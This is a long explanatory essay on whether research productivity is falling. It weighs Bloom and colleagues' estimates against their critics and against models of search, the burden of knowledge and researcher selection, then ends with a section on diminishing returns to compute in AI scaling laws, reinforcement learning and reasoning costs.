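Medicine has no β in the table because its results are not percentages. Life expectancy in the United States has risen by a fairly steady 1.8 years per decade since 1950, so Bloom and colleagues used years of life saved as the output. For each disease, they multiplied its share of deaths by the years of life a typical victim loses and by the percentage fall in its death rate. They measured effort by counting scientific publications or clinical trials, which other researchers often treat as an output of research.

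For cancer, research productivity fell by a factor of 1.2 between 1975 and 2006 if research is measured by publications, but by a factor of 4.8 if it is measured by clinical trials. Productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then declined. Each trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. Bloom and colleagues conclude that in some fields ideas may become easier to find before they become harder.

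Drug approvals show a late recovery like the one Scannell described. Research productivity had fallen to an eleventh of its 1970 level by 2007, but was back up to a fifth of that level by 2014. The decline is milder than Eroom's law describes, partly because Bloom and colleagues adjusted spending for graduates' wages and not just for inflation.

To check whether they had picked unusual fields, they also studied publicly traded American companies. Among the 469 firms they could follow across three decades, sales growth per unit of research fell ninefold on average, and it rose at only 12% of firms. This evidence is weaker, because sales can grow through advertising or a rival's failure as well as through new ideas. The main sample also leaves out decades in which a firm's sales shrank, although relaxing that rule changed the average decline only slightly.

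### Counting the researchers

The 18-fold figure for chips depends on what counts as chip research. Intel, for example, spent much of its later research budget on work other than shrinking transistors. About 75% of its patents concerned semiconductors in 1970, but only 8% did by 2010. When Bloom and colleagues weighted every company's research by its share of semiconductor patents, they found that effort rose 8-fold. With a broader measure, it rose 26-fold. These figures imply a β between 0.14 and 0.22, so diminishing returns in chips are mild under either measure.

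The choice of wage affects the estimate for the whole economy more than the estimate for chips. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, so graduates' wages may understate how much a good researcher's wage has risen. Bloom and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with wages growing one percentage point faster each year. The β for chips stayed at 0.2, while the β for the whole economy fell from 3.4 to 2.5.

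In a 2021 essay, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues argue that a few further adjustments could reverse the chip result. They start from the 8-fold rise and suppose that companies now work on twice as many uses of semiconductors, such as solar cells and sensors. Only half of the semiconductor research would then be about chip density, leaving a 4-fold rise.

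Next they suppose that the most gifted engineers have moved into software, so the typical chip researcher has slipped from the top 0.25% of ability to the top 0.75%. They estimate from studies of mathematically gifted children that this could cut ideas per person to a quarter, which would cancel the rest of the rise. Finally, they suppose that aging, bureaucratic companies make each researcher half as effective. On these assumptions, ideas have become twice as easy to find.

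Guzey and colleagues themselves consider it extremely unlikely that effort per doubling stayed constant. They offer the exercise to show how uncertain the 18-fold figure is. Only the first reduction, from 18 to 8, comes from data on the companies' research. The others are guesses, all of which lower the figure.

The point about talent is the most serious, because the wage adjustment corrects for it only if pay reflects ability. Guzey and colleagues point out that Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 1.2 times the average for male graduates. Such cases show that salaries can understate exceptional talent, but they don't show that chip companies have lost enough of it to explain an 8-fold or 18-fold rise.

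When many people work on the same problem, some duplicate each other's work, so doubling the number of researchers may produce less than twice as many ideas. Research productivity would then fall even if the headcount were perfect and ideas were no harder to find. Bloom and colleagues report that allowing for duplication makes the decline smaller but does not eliminate it. They say their main conclusion would hold even if they halved the growth of research effort, an adjustment they consider extreme.

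### Percentages or fixed amounts

Guzey and colleagues also object to the definition of an idea. Bloom and colleagues count an idea as a percentage improvement for chips, crops and the whole economy, but they count years for life expectancy because it has risen in a roughly straight line. Crop yields have also risen in a roughly straight line, yet Bloom and colleagues use percentages for them.

As with chips, the choice of unit can reverse the result. In the essay's invented history of wheat, the number of researchers stays the same from 1970 to 2010, while growth in yields slows from 3% to 2% a year. Research productivity falls by a third if measured by percentage growth, but rises by 80% if measured by bushels added each year, because 2% of the larger harvest is more than 3% of the original one.

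Guzey and colleagues accuse Bloom and colleagues of measuring medical progress in whichever unit makes it look steady. The measured flow of ideas is then constant by construction, so research productivity must fall whenever the number of researchers rises. Guzey and colleagues also conclude that results from different fields cannot support a general claim that ideas are getting harder to find.

Bloom and his three co-authors replied in September 2021, and Guzey and colleagues printed the reply with their essay. They agreed that ideas have no natural unit and said they focused on exponential growth because it underlies the long rise in living standards. They argued that if a growing number of researchers produces only straight-line progress, exponential progress must be even harder to achieve. They also questioned whether the world had as many researchers of constant quality working on Moore's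 law in 1975 as in 2005.

The reply is a good defense of the narrower claim that each further percent of growth takes more research. It doesn't establish that a scientist in 2010 found it harder than one in 1970 to think of something that would add three bushels to an acre of wheat. The paper's title suggests this second claim, and Guzey and colleagues complain that its authors repeated it to the general public without explaining their special meaning of "idea".

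### Total factor productivity

For the whole economy, A stands for total factor productivity, the amount a country produces from a given amount of labor and capital. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity on this measure had fallen 41-fold since the 1930s. Most of the fall comes from a 23-fold rise in research effort, since growth slowed by less than a factor of two.

Economists calculate total factor productivity as the output left unexplained after they account for labor and capital. It can fall because of a recession or bad management, even if inventors are doing well. Guzey and colleagues note that the American figure fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982. Over the same years, the transistor count of a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and crop yields rose by 16%. Italy's total factor productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970, though its output per person had doubled.

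Total factor productivity also misses gains from free products. Wikipedia offers far more articles than the printed Encyclopaedia Britannica did but has almost no sales, so measured output fell when readers switched, even though they were better off. Guzey and colleagues conclude that economists should never use total factor productivity to measure innovation.

These are strong reasons to distrust the exact β of 3.4, but weaker reasons to think that research productivity has stayed constant. If official statistics had always understated true growth by half, β would be 1.7. For research productivity to have stayed constant, ideas would have to arrive 23 times as fast as in the 1930s, with almost none of the increase showing up in the statistics. The 2021 reply did not address total factor productivity directly.

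Bloom and colleagues' usual measure of research effort for the whole economy is broad, and includes spending on software, books, music and films. In the online appendix, they report that the number of full-time researchers in the United States rose by a very similar amount.

### Patents per research dollar

The most detailed challenge came in May 2026 from Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They point out that Bloom and colleagues compared research spending directly with economic growth, which assumes that more ideas always produce proportionally more growth. Fort and colleagues examined separately whether research still produces ideas and whether ideas still produce growth.

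They measured ideas by counting patents, which they matched to confidential Census records covering nearly all private American employers. Their patent figures run from 1977 to 2016. Over roughly that period, patents per research dollar rose to about 1.5 times the initial level, with dollars adjusted for consumer prices instead of graduates' wages.

Counting every patent equally could be misleading if companies had begun to patent trivial inventions. Fort and colleagues therefore also counted citations from other companies' patents and "breakthroughs", which are patents whose text differs from earlier ones but resembles later ones. Both measures ended higher per research dollar than they began, though breakthroughs surged during the computer and internet boom of the 1980s and 1990s, fell sharply, and then began to recover.

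They next asked how many more patents a company obtains when it does more research. In the late 1970s, a company with 10% more accumulated research spending tended to obtain about 2.5% more patents, and by 2012–2016 almost 5% more. Economists call this ratio of percentages an elasticity, and it rose from 0.26 to 0.48. An elasticity below 1 means diminishing returns, and doubling a company's research went with only about 20% more patents at first and about 40% more by the end. These are correlations, so something else, such as a promising new market, could have raised both spending and patents.

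Some of Fort and colleagues' results support the opposite view. Among companies listed on the stock market, patents per research dollar ended lower than they began. Fort and colleagues argue that these companies have become less representative, since their share of American patents fell from 63% to 55%. They also tested for a decline in patenting common to all companies after allowing for research effort. Only two of 18 tests showed a clear long-term decline, but one of them was the most direct test, which compared patents granted with research spending.

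The disagreement with Bloom and colleagues is smaller than the titles of the papers suggest, because they define research productivity differently. Fort and colleagues divide the number of new patents by research effort, whereas Bloom and colleagues divide a percentage growth rate by research effort. An invented example shows how the first measure can rise while the second falls:

| | Earlier year | Later year |
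|---|---|---|
| Existing patents | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Research spending | $100 million | $300 million |
| New patents | 100 | 450 |
| New patents per $1 million | 1 | 1.5 |
| Growth in total patents | 10% | 4.5% |
| Growth per $100 million | 10% | 1.5% |

In the equation, the number of new ideas per unit of effort is proportional to A^(1−β), which rises with A whenever β is less than 1. If patents captured all ideas, a rise in patents per research dollar would therefore be compatible with a β like that of chips, but not with a β of 3.4 for the economy. The growth rate of all American patents rose over the period, but research spending roughly tripled, so the patent growth rate would also have had to triple to keep growth per dollar constant.

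Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents do not cover all ideas. Companies keep some inventions secret, and many useful ideas never qualify for a patent. If unpatented ideas matter more for growth and have become harder to find, patent counts would not show the problem.

They find the second step, the link between patents and growth, somewhat reassuring. In the late 1970s, when companies' patent collections grew 10 percentage points faster, their sales per worker tended to grow 1.2 points faster over five years. By 2012–2017 the difference was 3.7 points. Growth that patents did not explain weakened after the early 2000s, perhaps because knowledge now spreads less easily between companies. That would mean growth takes more research even if inventors are as productive as ever.

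Fort and colleagues also question what β means. Bloom and colleagues can fit almost any record of research effort and growth by choosing a different β for each industry or period. A good fit therefore describes how the two moved together, but doesn't show that accumulated knowledge makes research harder.

### Are scientific papers becoming less disruptive?

Scientific discoveries rarely have an output as easy to measure as transistor counts, so researchers have turned to citations. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, a study of about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They called a paper disruptive if later authors cite it without citing the older work it builds on, as though it had made that work unnecessary. Their score for each paper is:

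(i − j) / (i + j + k)

Here i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite only its references. If these numbers are 6, 2 and 2, the score is 0.4. Scores can range from −1 to 1. Park, Leahey and Funk found that the average score fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in each broad field of science. But the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers grew enormously.

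In 2024 Holst and colleagues argued in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that faulty records had produced the trend. If a database lists no references for a paper, j and k are both zero, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Such entries are more common among older papers. Holst and colleagues checked original documents and found that most of these papers contained references the database had missed. They concluded that the average score had fallen because these false maximum scores had become rarer.

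Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that the decline remains statistically significant when they exclude papers without recorded references. They also objected that the database Holst and colleagues used had almost three times as many such papers as their own. The size of the decline is still in doubt, because a statistically significant decline could be much smaller than the 90% originally reported. The score also doesn't measure research effort, and it can fall because scientists start citing more older work, even if their discoveries are as original as before.

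## Why would research become harder as a field matures?

Economists have several explanations for falling research productivity, which lead to different forecasts. If researchers have already found most of the good ideas, or newcomers must learn more before they can contribute, research will stay hard. If a field has hired less able people, or too many people doing the same work, productivity should stop falling when the hiring slows. Other forces, such as better instruments, make research easier, and theory alone cannot determine the net effect.

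### Research as a series of random draws

*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) treats research as a search. The quality of each technique a researcher tries is a random draw, and industry uses only the best technique found so far. Any of the first n draws is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the latest one sets a record is 1/n. That is 10% for the tenth draw and 0.1% for the thousandth. This holds whatever the probability distribution, as Charles Jones (2022) points out in *Recipes and Economic Growth*. Breakthroughs therefore become rarer as the search continues, but their size depends on how common extremely good draws are (the distribution's upper tail).

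Suppose quality is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. On average, n draws split that range into n + 1 equal gaps, so the best draw lies one gap below the top, at n/(n + 1). Quality can never exceed 1, and halving the best draw's distance from 1 takes about twice as many draws.

Now suppose quality follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1. The chance that a draw exceeds x is exp(−x), which never reaches zero, so quality has no ceiling. The expected best of n draws is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, or roughly ln n + 0.58, where ln is the natural logarithm. Every tenfold increase in draws adds about 2.3, so each equal gain in quality requires multiplying the total number of draws by the same factor. If that total grows by a steady percentage each year, the expected best rises by about the same amount each year, and its percentage growth falls toward zero.

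With a power-law (Pareto) tail, the chance that a draw exceeds x is x^(−β), and the best of n draws grows in proportion to n^(1/β). If β is 2, doubling the best quality always takes four times as many draws, and steady growth in draws produces steady growth in quality. This β equals the one in the previous section's equation if each researcher makes a fixed number of draws a year.

The table gives the expected best draw in each case, with β at 2 for the power law:

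| Draws so far | Uniform | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 5.2 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 7.5 | 56 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 14.4 | 1,772 |

Going from a thousand draws to a million produces about seven new records in all three cases. Together they improve the best quality by 0.1% in the uniform case, by 92% in the exponential case and 32-fold in the power-law case. Counting breakthroughs therefore cannot show whether a field is near a ceiling. The margins between records are more informative, because they shrink toward zero in the uniform case, stay about the same size in the exponential case, and stay about the same percentage of the previous record in the power-law case.

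Kortum wanted to explain why American research employment had risen sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. A power-law tail fits those facts, because a steadily growing number of draws produces a constant flow of records, each a similar percentage better than the last. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of the years 1915, 1950 and 1985. But in 2019 they received 186,000, and the total including foreign inventors was 390,000. In an earlier version of *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2021), Jones notes that, in Kortum's model, this rise in patents would mean eight times as much economic growth, which did not happen. Changes in patent law may explain part of the increase.

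Chips fit the model poorly too. With β at about 0.2, a random technique that beat the current chip would have an 87% chance of being at least twice as good, since 2^(−0.2) is 0.87. Engineers would not expect gains that large so often. The model treats each technique as an independent draw from a fixed pool, but engineers improve on the previous generation of chips. Screening soil bacteria for antibiotics is much closer to what Kortum had in mind.

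### The burden of knowledge

Benjamin Jones (2008) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* that research can become harder even if good ideas are not running out. Everyone is born knowing nothing, so as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or they can specialize more narrowly and rely on colleagues for the rest. Jones gives the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the original idea and Stan Mazor helped develop it, but neither knew how to turn it into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin.

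Jones tested the idea on 2.1 million American patents granted between 1975 and 1999. Patents don't list inventors' ages, so he matched names and postal codes to a public website of birthdays, which gave him ages for about 56,000 people. He measured specialization by how often solo inventors switched fields from one patent to the next.

| Measure | Change | Technical fields with the same trend, out of 36 |
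|---|---|---|
| Inventors per patent | From 1.73 to 2.33 | 36 |
| Age at first invention | Up 0.66 years per decade | 29 |
| Chance that a solo inventor switches fields | Down about 6% per decade | 34 |

The age figure covers only people who got their first recorded patent after 1985 and were between 25 and 35 at the time. These limits avoid mistaking experienced inventors for beginners, but they also exclude anyone whose training delayed their first patent past 35, so the figure may understate the change. The people he could match were also not a random sample of inventors.

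Larger teams alone would be weak evidence, since cheaper travel and communication also make collaboration easier, so Jones compared fields at the same point in time. He measured the depth of knowledge behind a patent by counting the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Patents with more knowledge behind them had larger teams, and their solo inventors switched fields less often. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices.

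However, inventors in deep fields did not start later. The average age at first invention was about 29 in 31 of the 36 fields. To reconcile this with the theory, Jones argues that people choose their careers partly by comparing the rewards with the years of training. Few would enter a field that demanded ten extra years of study for the same income, so deeper fields have to divide the knowledge among more specialists. Training can still lengthen in every field over time, because growing markets make inventions more valuable, which makes extra study worthwhile. The explanation is plausible, though Jones built the model to explain a result he had already found.

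The trend also appears among leading scientists. History News Network's *Science discoveries getting rarer, made by older researchers* reports Jones's finding that the average age at which Nobel laureates did their prizewinning work rose by almost six years during the twentieth century.

If the burden of knowledge is the main problem, anything that helps researchers reach the frontier sooner should help, such as better textbooks or a discovery that makes older knowledge unnecessary. Neither would help much if the main problem were that the good ideas had already been found.

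### Less able researchers and repeated work

Research productivity can also fall because a field grows. If the most able people become researchers first, each expansion brings in people less suited to the work. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, while their share of the labor force tripled.

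Ekerdt and Wu inferred ability from pay. In surveys that followed the same people over time, researchers who left for other jobs earned less than researchers who stayed. This suggests that people on the borderline of a research career are less able than the average researcher. Ekerdt and Wu then used the widening spread of pay since 1960 to estimate how researchers' average ability had changed in earlier decades. Most of the decline came from the expansion of college education. The share of college graduates who do research fell, which raised average ability slightly.

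In a later summary of the paper, which uses data up to 2021, Ekerdt and Wu conclude that research productivity has really fallen half as much as other economists have reported. An apparent eightfold fall would then be a fourfold fall for researchers of constant ability. This correction is smaller than the fourfold loss of talent that Guzey and colleagues suggested for chips, but it is based on data. Researchers' average ability stops falling once the share of people in research stops rising, and Ekerdt and Wu find that allowing for this raises the long-run growth predicted by a broad class of economic models by a factor of 1.85. If the same correction applied to the β of 3.4 for the whole economy, β would fall to about 1.8.

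Pay is an imperfect measure of research ability, as Steve Wozniak's modest salary showed, so evidence that doesn't depend on pay is useful. In an appendix, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) compare test scores from two national surveys that began following young Americans in 1979 and 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later group had lower and more widely spread scores, while other workers' scores did not change in this way. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) also cite a study of Denmark, where the average IQ of new doctoral students fell substantially after the government added places in 2002.

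The patent evidence in the appendix is harder to interpret. Inventors who started in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that the newer inventors may be just as able but have less useful experience, perhaps because of the burden of knowledge.

A larger field also repeats more of its own work. Suppose there are 1,000 promising experiments and ten laboratories each independently pick 100 at random. The chance that all ten miss a given experiment is 0.9^10, or 35%, so together they cover about 650. Twenty laboratories would cover about 880, only 35% more. Economists often represent this duplication by raising the number of researchers to a power λ between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers produce only twice as many ideas.

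Benjamin Jones assumes duplication in his model but does not measure it. One sign of it would be several teams announcing the same result within months of each other. This differs from the antibiotic chemists' problem of repeatedly finding streptothricin, which even a single laboratory working alone would have had.

It would help distinguish these explanations if half the researchers in a field left, starting with the least suited. Those who stayed would become more productive on average if poor selection or duplication had been holding the field back, but not if the remaining ideas were hard to find or took decades of study to reach. Real cuts seldom remove the least suited people first, so they are a much messier test.

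### Institutions and incentives

Rules such as stricter drug approval requirements can make researchers less productive even if neither the ideas nor the people have changed. Funding rules can also fall behind the way research is done. According to History News Network, Benjamin Jones argues that much of science policy still assumes a lone young investigator can make breakthroughs. If progress now depends on teams of specialists, grants designed for individuals will fund the wrong kind of project.

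Signs of an institutional cause would be a change in productivity soon after a change in the rules, or a lasting productivity gap between organizations that work on the same problem with similar staff and equipment. Such comparisons are difficult because other things usually change along with the rules, as they did when Congress deregulated the railroads. Institutional explanations are plausible in particular cases, but it is hard to estimate how much of the general decline they explain.

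### What makes research easier

Better instruments let researchers test more ideas or test them more intelligently. In the exponential version of the search model, a machine that makes testing ten times as fast eventually adds about 2.3 to the best quality. This permanent gain happens only once, so machines have to keep getting faster to sustain progress. A better test can be worth more than a faster one, as it was when Merck discovered the antibiotic platensimycin.

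Researchers can also combine existing ideas, and each new idea doubles the number of possible combinations. With 20 ingredients, each of which can be in a recipe or left out, there are 2^20 recipes, or about a million. Charles Jones shows that combining ideas can sustain growth when very good ideas are rare. If the quality of recipes follows an exponential distribution, the best of 2^N recipes has a quality of about 0.69 × N. Quality then rises by 2% a year if researchers increase the number of ingredients they have explored by 2% a year, whereas percentage growth would dwindle with ordinary search.

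Combinations don't always overcome diminishing returns. If quality has a fixed maximum, no number of recipes can exceed it. For some quality distributions with tails thinner than the exponential, even this rapid growth in the number of recipes produces only linear progress.

Jones's model implies that researchers should find a growing number of valuable ideas, most of them only slightly better than what came before. Patent and publication counts support the prediction that the number of ideas will grow. Patenting grew in 121 of 129 technical fields between 1950 and 1990, and the number of academic publications has grown by 3.3% to 4.4% a year since 1970, depending on the database. Jones also cites a study by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, in which the share of American patents that combine technologies in a new way rose from 50% in the 1800s to more than 75% in recent decades. This confirms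 that inventors rely on combinations, but it doesn't show that combinations have made inventing easier.

Nobody can test so many recipes, since fifty ingredients already give about a million billion. The economist George Akerlof reportedly remarked that most combinations must be like "chicken ice cream". Jones answers this objection by arguing that researchers can discard such ideas at a glance, much as chess grandmasters ignore most legal moves. That works when people understand a field well enough to recognize a bad idea. But antibiotic researchers often could not tell from a molecule's structure whether it would enter a bacterium, so they had to test it.

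Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) also argues that the ultimate limit on growth is the difficulty of turning potential ideas into usable ones, even if potential ideas are plentiful. Recombining existing ideas could even do harm if it draws effort away from more original work. Teng, an economist at Yale, asks whether recombination crowds out fundamentally new ideas or sustains progress, and the theory allows either.

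Old fields also open new ones. Semiconductor research produced the light-emitting diode, which gave lighting engineers far more room for improvement than the filament bulb. In the search model, a new field offers a new distribution to draw from, possibly with a higher ceiling. It may also have less accumulated knowledge to master. But a new field helps only if it serves the purpose people care about, and nothing in the model determines when one will appear.

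### Why the net effect is an empirical question

Ekerdt and Wu combine the effects of past knowledge in a single equation:

New ideas per year = A^φ × S

A is the stock of existing ideas, and S is research effort adjusted for ability. If φ (phi) is positive, past discoveries make each researcher more productive, because new instruments and the chance to combine existing ideas outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ones. If φ is negative, past discoveries make new ones harder to find. This is the previous section's equation in another form, with φ equal to 1 − β.

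For chips, a β of 0.2 gives a φ of 0.8, so after each doubling of density a researcher can add about 1.7 times as many transistors per chip, even though the next doubling takes slightly more research. For the whole economy, a β of 3.4 gives a φ of −2.4, so each doubling of productivity cuts a researcher's absolute contribution to about a fifth of what it was. Both values are consistent with economic theory, so economists have to estimate φ from records of effort and progress.

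In Benjamin Jones's model, the burden of knowledge slows growth in much the same way as a shortage of good ideas, so even a good estimate of φ would not show why research had become harder. Distinguishing the two requires other evidence, such as how long researchers train and how much each new record improves on the last.

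## How much does extra compute buy in AI?

Extra compute makes language models better at predicting text, but cutting their error by the same percentage again takes many times as much compute as the previous cut. AI companies have offset these steep diminishing returns by multiplying their spending every year. They have also found new uses for compute, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. The best performance available costs more than it used to, even though the cost of any given level of performance has fallen sharply.

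### The first scaling laws

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its prediction error, or loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the actual next token. A loss of 2.3 means the model typically assigned the actual next token a probability of about 10%.

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the errors of many models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form:

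L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

C is compute, and A is a constant. L∞ is the irreducible error, which remains however much compute a developer uses, because nobody can predict every word of a text. The second term is the reducible error, and α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found an α of about 0.05 for well-chosen model sizes. At that value, ten times the compute cuts the error by 11%, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving the error takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. Their formula treated the whole error as reducible, although they acknowledged that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero.

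### What Chinchilla changed

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best use of ten times the compute was to train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text.

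Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They concluded that when compute grows tenfold, model size and the amount of training text should each grow by about 3.2 times. To test this they built Chinchilla, which used the same amount of compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests and cost less to run. Some of the apparent diminishing returns had therefore come from dividing compute poorly between model size and text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the earlier preference for larger models to extrapolation from the early stages of training, which made those models look better than they were.

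Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula with separate terms for model size and data:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the irreducible error. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. The corrected values are 1.82 for E, 0.35 for α and 0.37 for β. With the best division of compute, the reducible error falls in proportion to C^(−0.18), so ten times the compute cuts it by 34%. Halving it takes about 49 times the compute, compared with about 88 times under the original values.

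The table applies the corrected formula. Its last column converts the total error into the probability that the model typically gives the right token.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible error | Total error | Fall in total error | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 0.49 | 2.31 | – | 10.0% |
| 10^22 | 0.32 | 2.14 | 7.1% | 11.8% |
| 10^23 | 0.21 | 2.03 | 5.1% | 13.1% |
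| 10^24 | 0.14 | 1.96 | 3.6% | 14.1% |
| 10^25 | 0.09 | 1.91 | 2.4% | 14.8% |
| 10^26 | 0.06 | 1.88 | 1.7% | 15.3% |
| No limit | 0 | 1.82 | – | 16.2% |

Most of the apparent improvement from a million-fold to a 49-fold increase in compute per halving of error comes from a difference in what counts as error. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent describes total error, and by that measure the Chinchilla formula gives smaller gains than theirs.

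The lower rows are extrapolations, since the training runs behind the formula used at most about 5 × 10^22 FLOP each. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to small training runs and found that it poorly predicted larger ones, which used up to 50 times as much compute as the largest of the small runs. The estimate of E also has a standard error of 0.03, which is half the reducible error left at 10^26 FLOP, so the formula is a poor guide to how much improvement remains at that scale. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) acknowledges that such extrapolations stop being useful once the irreducible error dominates.

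Hoffmann and colleagues' result implies that training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest error for a given amount of training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that companies now deliberately go far beyond this ratio to get a small model that is cheap to run.

### Is scaling a poor bargain?

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the scaling laws are evidence of poor but predictable returns. If accuracy is 1 divided by the error, an α of 0.05 means that the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists would rarely consider a problem tractable if its compute requirements grew this fast. Ord points out that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each improved visibly on the last, but each took about 70 times as much compute as the one before.

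Ord adds that the Chinchilla results are even worse, because their curve bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes. An irreducible error, which no model could avoid, would produce this bend, and subtracting it straightens the line. Whether the returns are worse therefore depends on whether that error should count against a model. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, 70 times the compute roughly halves the avoidable error. This is a much better return than the 20th power implies, though it still takes a lot of compute.

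The bigger difficulty with Ord's argument is that few people buy AI systems to predict the next token. A small fall in error can matter a great deal on a long task, where a single mistake may ruin the result. Suppose a model makes a fatal mistake on 5% of steps, and each tenfold increase in compute cuts that rate by 34%:

| Compute | Mistakes per step | Success on a 100-step task | Steps it can complete half the time |
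|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 10 | 3.3% | 3.4% | 21 |
| 100 | 2.2% | 11% | 31 |
| 1,000 | 1.5% | 23% | 47 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 38% | 71 |

The mistake rate falls by only four percentage points, while success on the long task rises more than sixtyfold. The example assumes that mistakes on tasks fall in line with the reducible error, which no scaling law guarantees. But the idea of a constant risk of failure has some support. According to *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord has argued that a constant risk for each minute a task would take a person can explain why AI agents do worse on longer tasks.

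Returns look flat on other task measures. An older analysis by CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, put the pass rate of AI-written programs at about 65% for a model with a $10 million computing budget and 75% for one with $100 million. It projected only 80% for $1 billion and 90% for $1 trillion. But the record had already passed 90%, because users had found better ways to apply existing models. The projection covered only one way of using compute, with everything else held fixed.

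Ord accepts that the practical value of AI may grow much faster than its measured accuracy. If a slightly better model can do work worth billions of dollars, spending 70 times as much on it may make sense. He shows that companies pay a lot for each improvement in prediction, but he doesn't settle whether the improvement is worth the price.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since 2024, companies have put more of their compute into two other uses. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. A finished model can also use more compute at run time by writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI combined the two in o1, which it announced in September 2024 with a chart of the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students.

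*How well does RL scale?* (Ord, 2025) concludes that RL scales "surprisingly poorly" and helps mostly by letting models make good use of longer reasoning. On OpenAI's chart, 100 times as much reasoning raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. At half the gain per tenfold increase in compute, RL would need 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from 100 times as much reasoning.

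Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that longer reasoning often gives the better return on problems a model can already solve. But the 10,000-fold figure is a rough estimate from an early system. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's compute axes, and Ord had to read the slopes from a handful of points. Researchers have since improved RL methods. In a smaller experiment that Epoch AI cites, one method gained more than twice as much accuracy per tenfold increase in compute as another.

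RL can also let a model do tasks that it could not do before with any amount of reasoning. These tasks often need more steps, so users still pay for long outputs. A company can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but it pays for reasoning again with every answer. An extra $100 million of training adds 10 cents per answer over a billion answers, whereas ten times as much reasoning makes every answer cost about ten times as much.

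The early costs could be very high. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a version of its o3 model on visual puzzles. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord guessed that a person would solve one of these puzzles for less than $5.

The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls over time, because companies can train smaller models to imitate larger ones and shorten their reasoning. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached about the same score with 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold per year.

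The new reasoning methods have produced large gains overall. The highest score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since o1-mini and o1-preview appeared. Models without this kind of reasoning have improved by 6 points a year. Nobody outside the AI companies can say how much compute each point took.

### What the work costs compared with a person

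Rising AI bills could mean that models are doing longer jobs, which would also cost more if a person did them, or that they are using more compute for the same job. Only the second makes AI less competitive with human labor.

The research organization METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, estimates that frontier models complete tasks of that length for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as the tasks have grown longer. At that rate, a model would complete a task worth $1,000 of human labor for about $30, and one twice as long for about $60.

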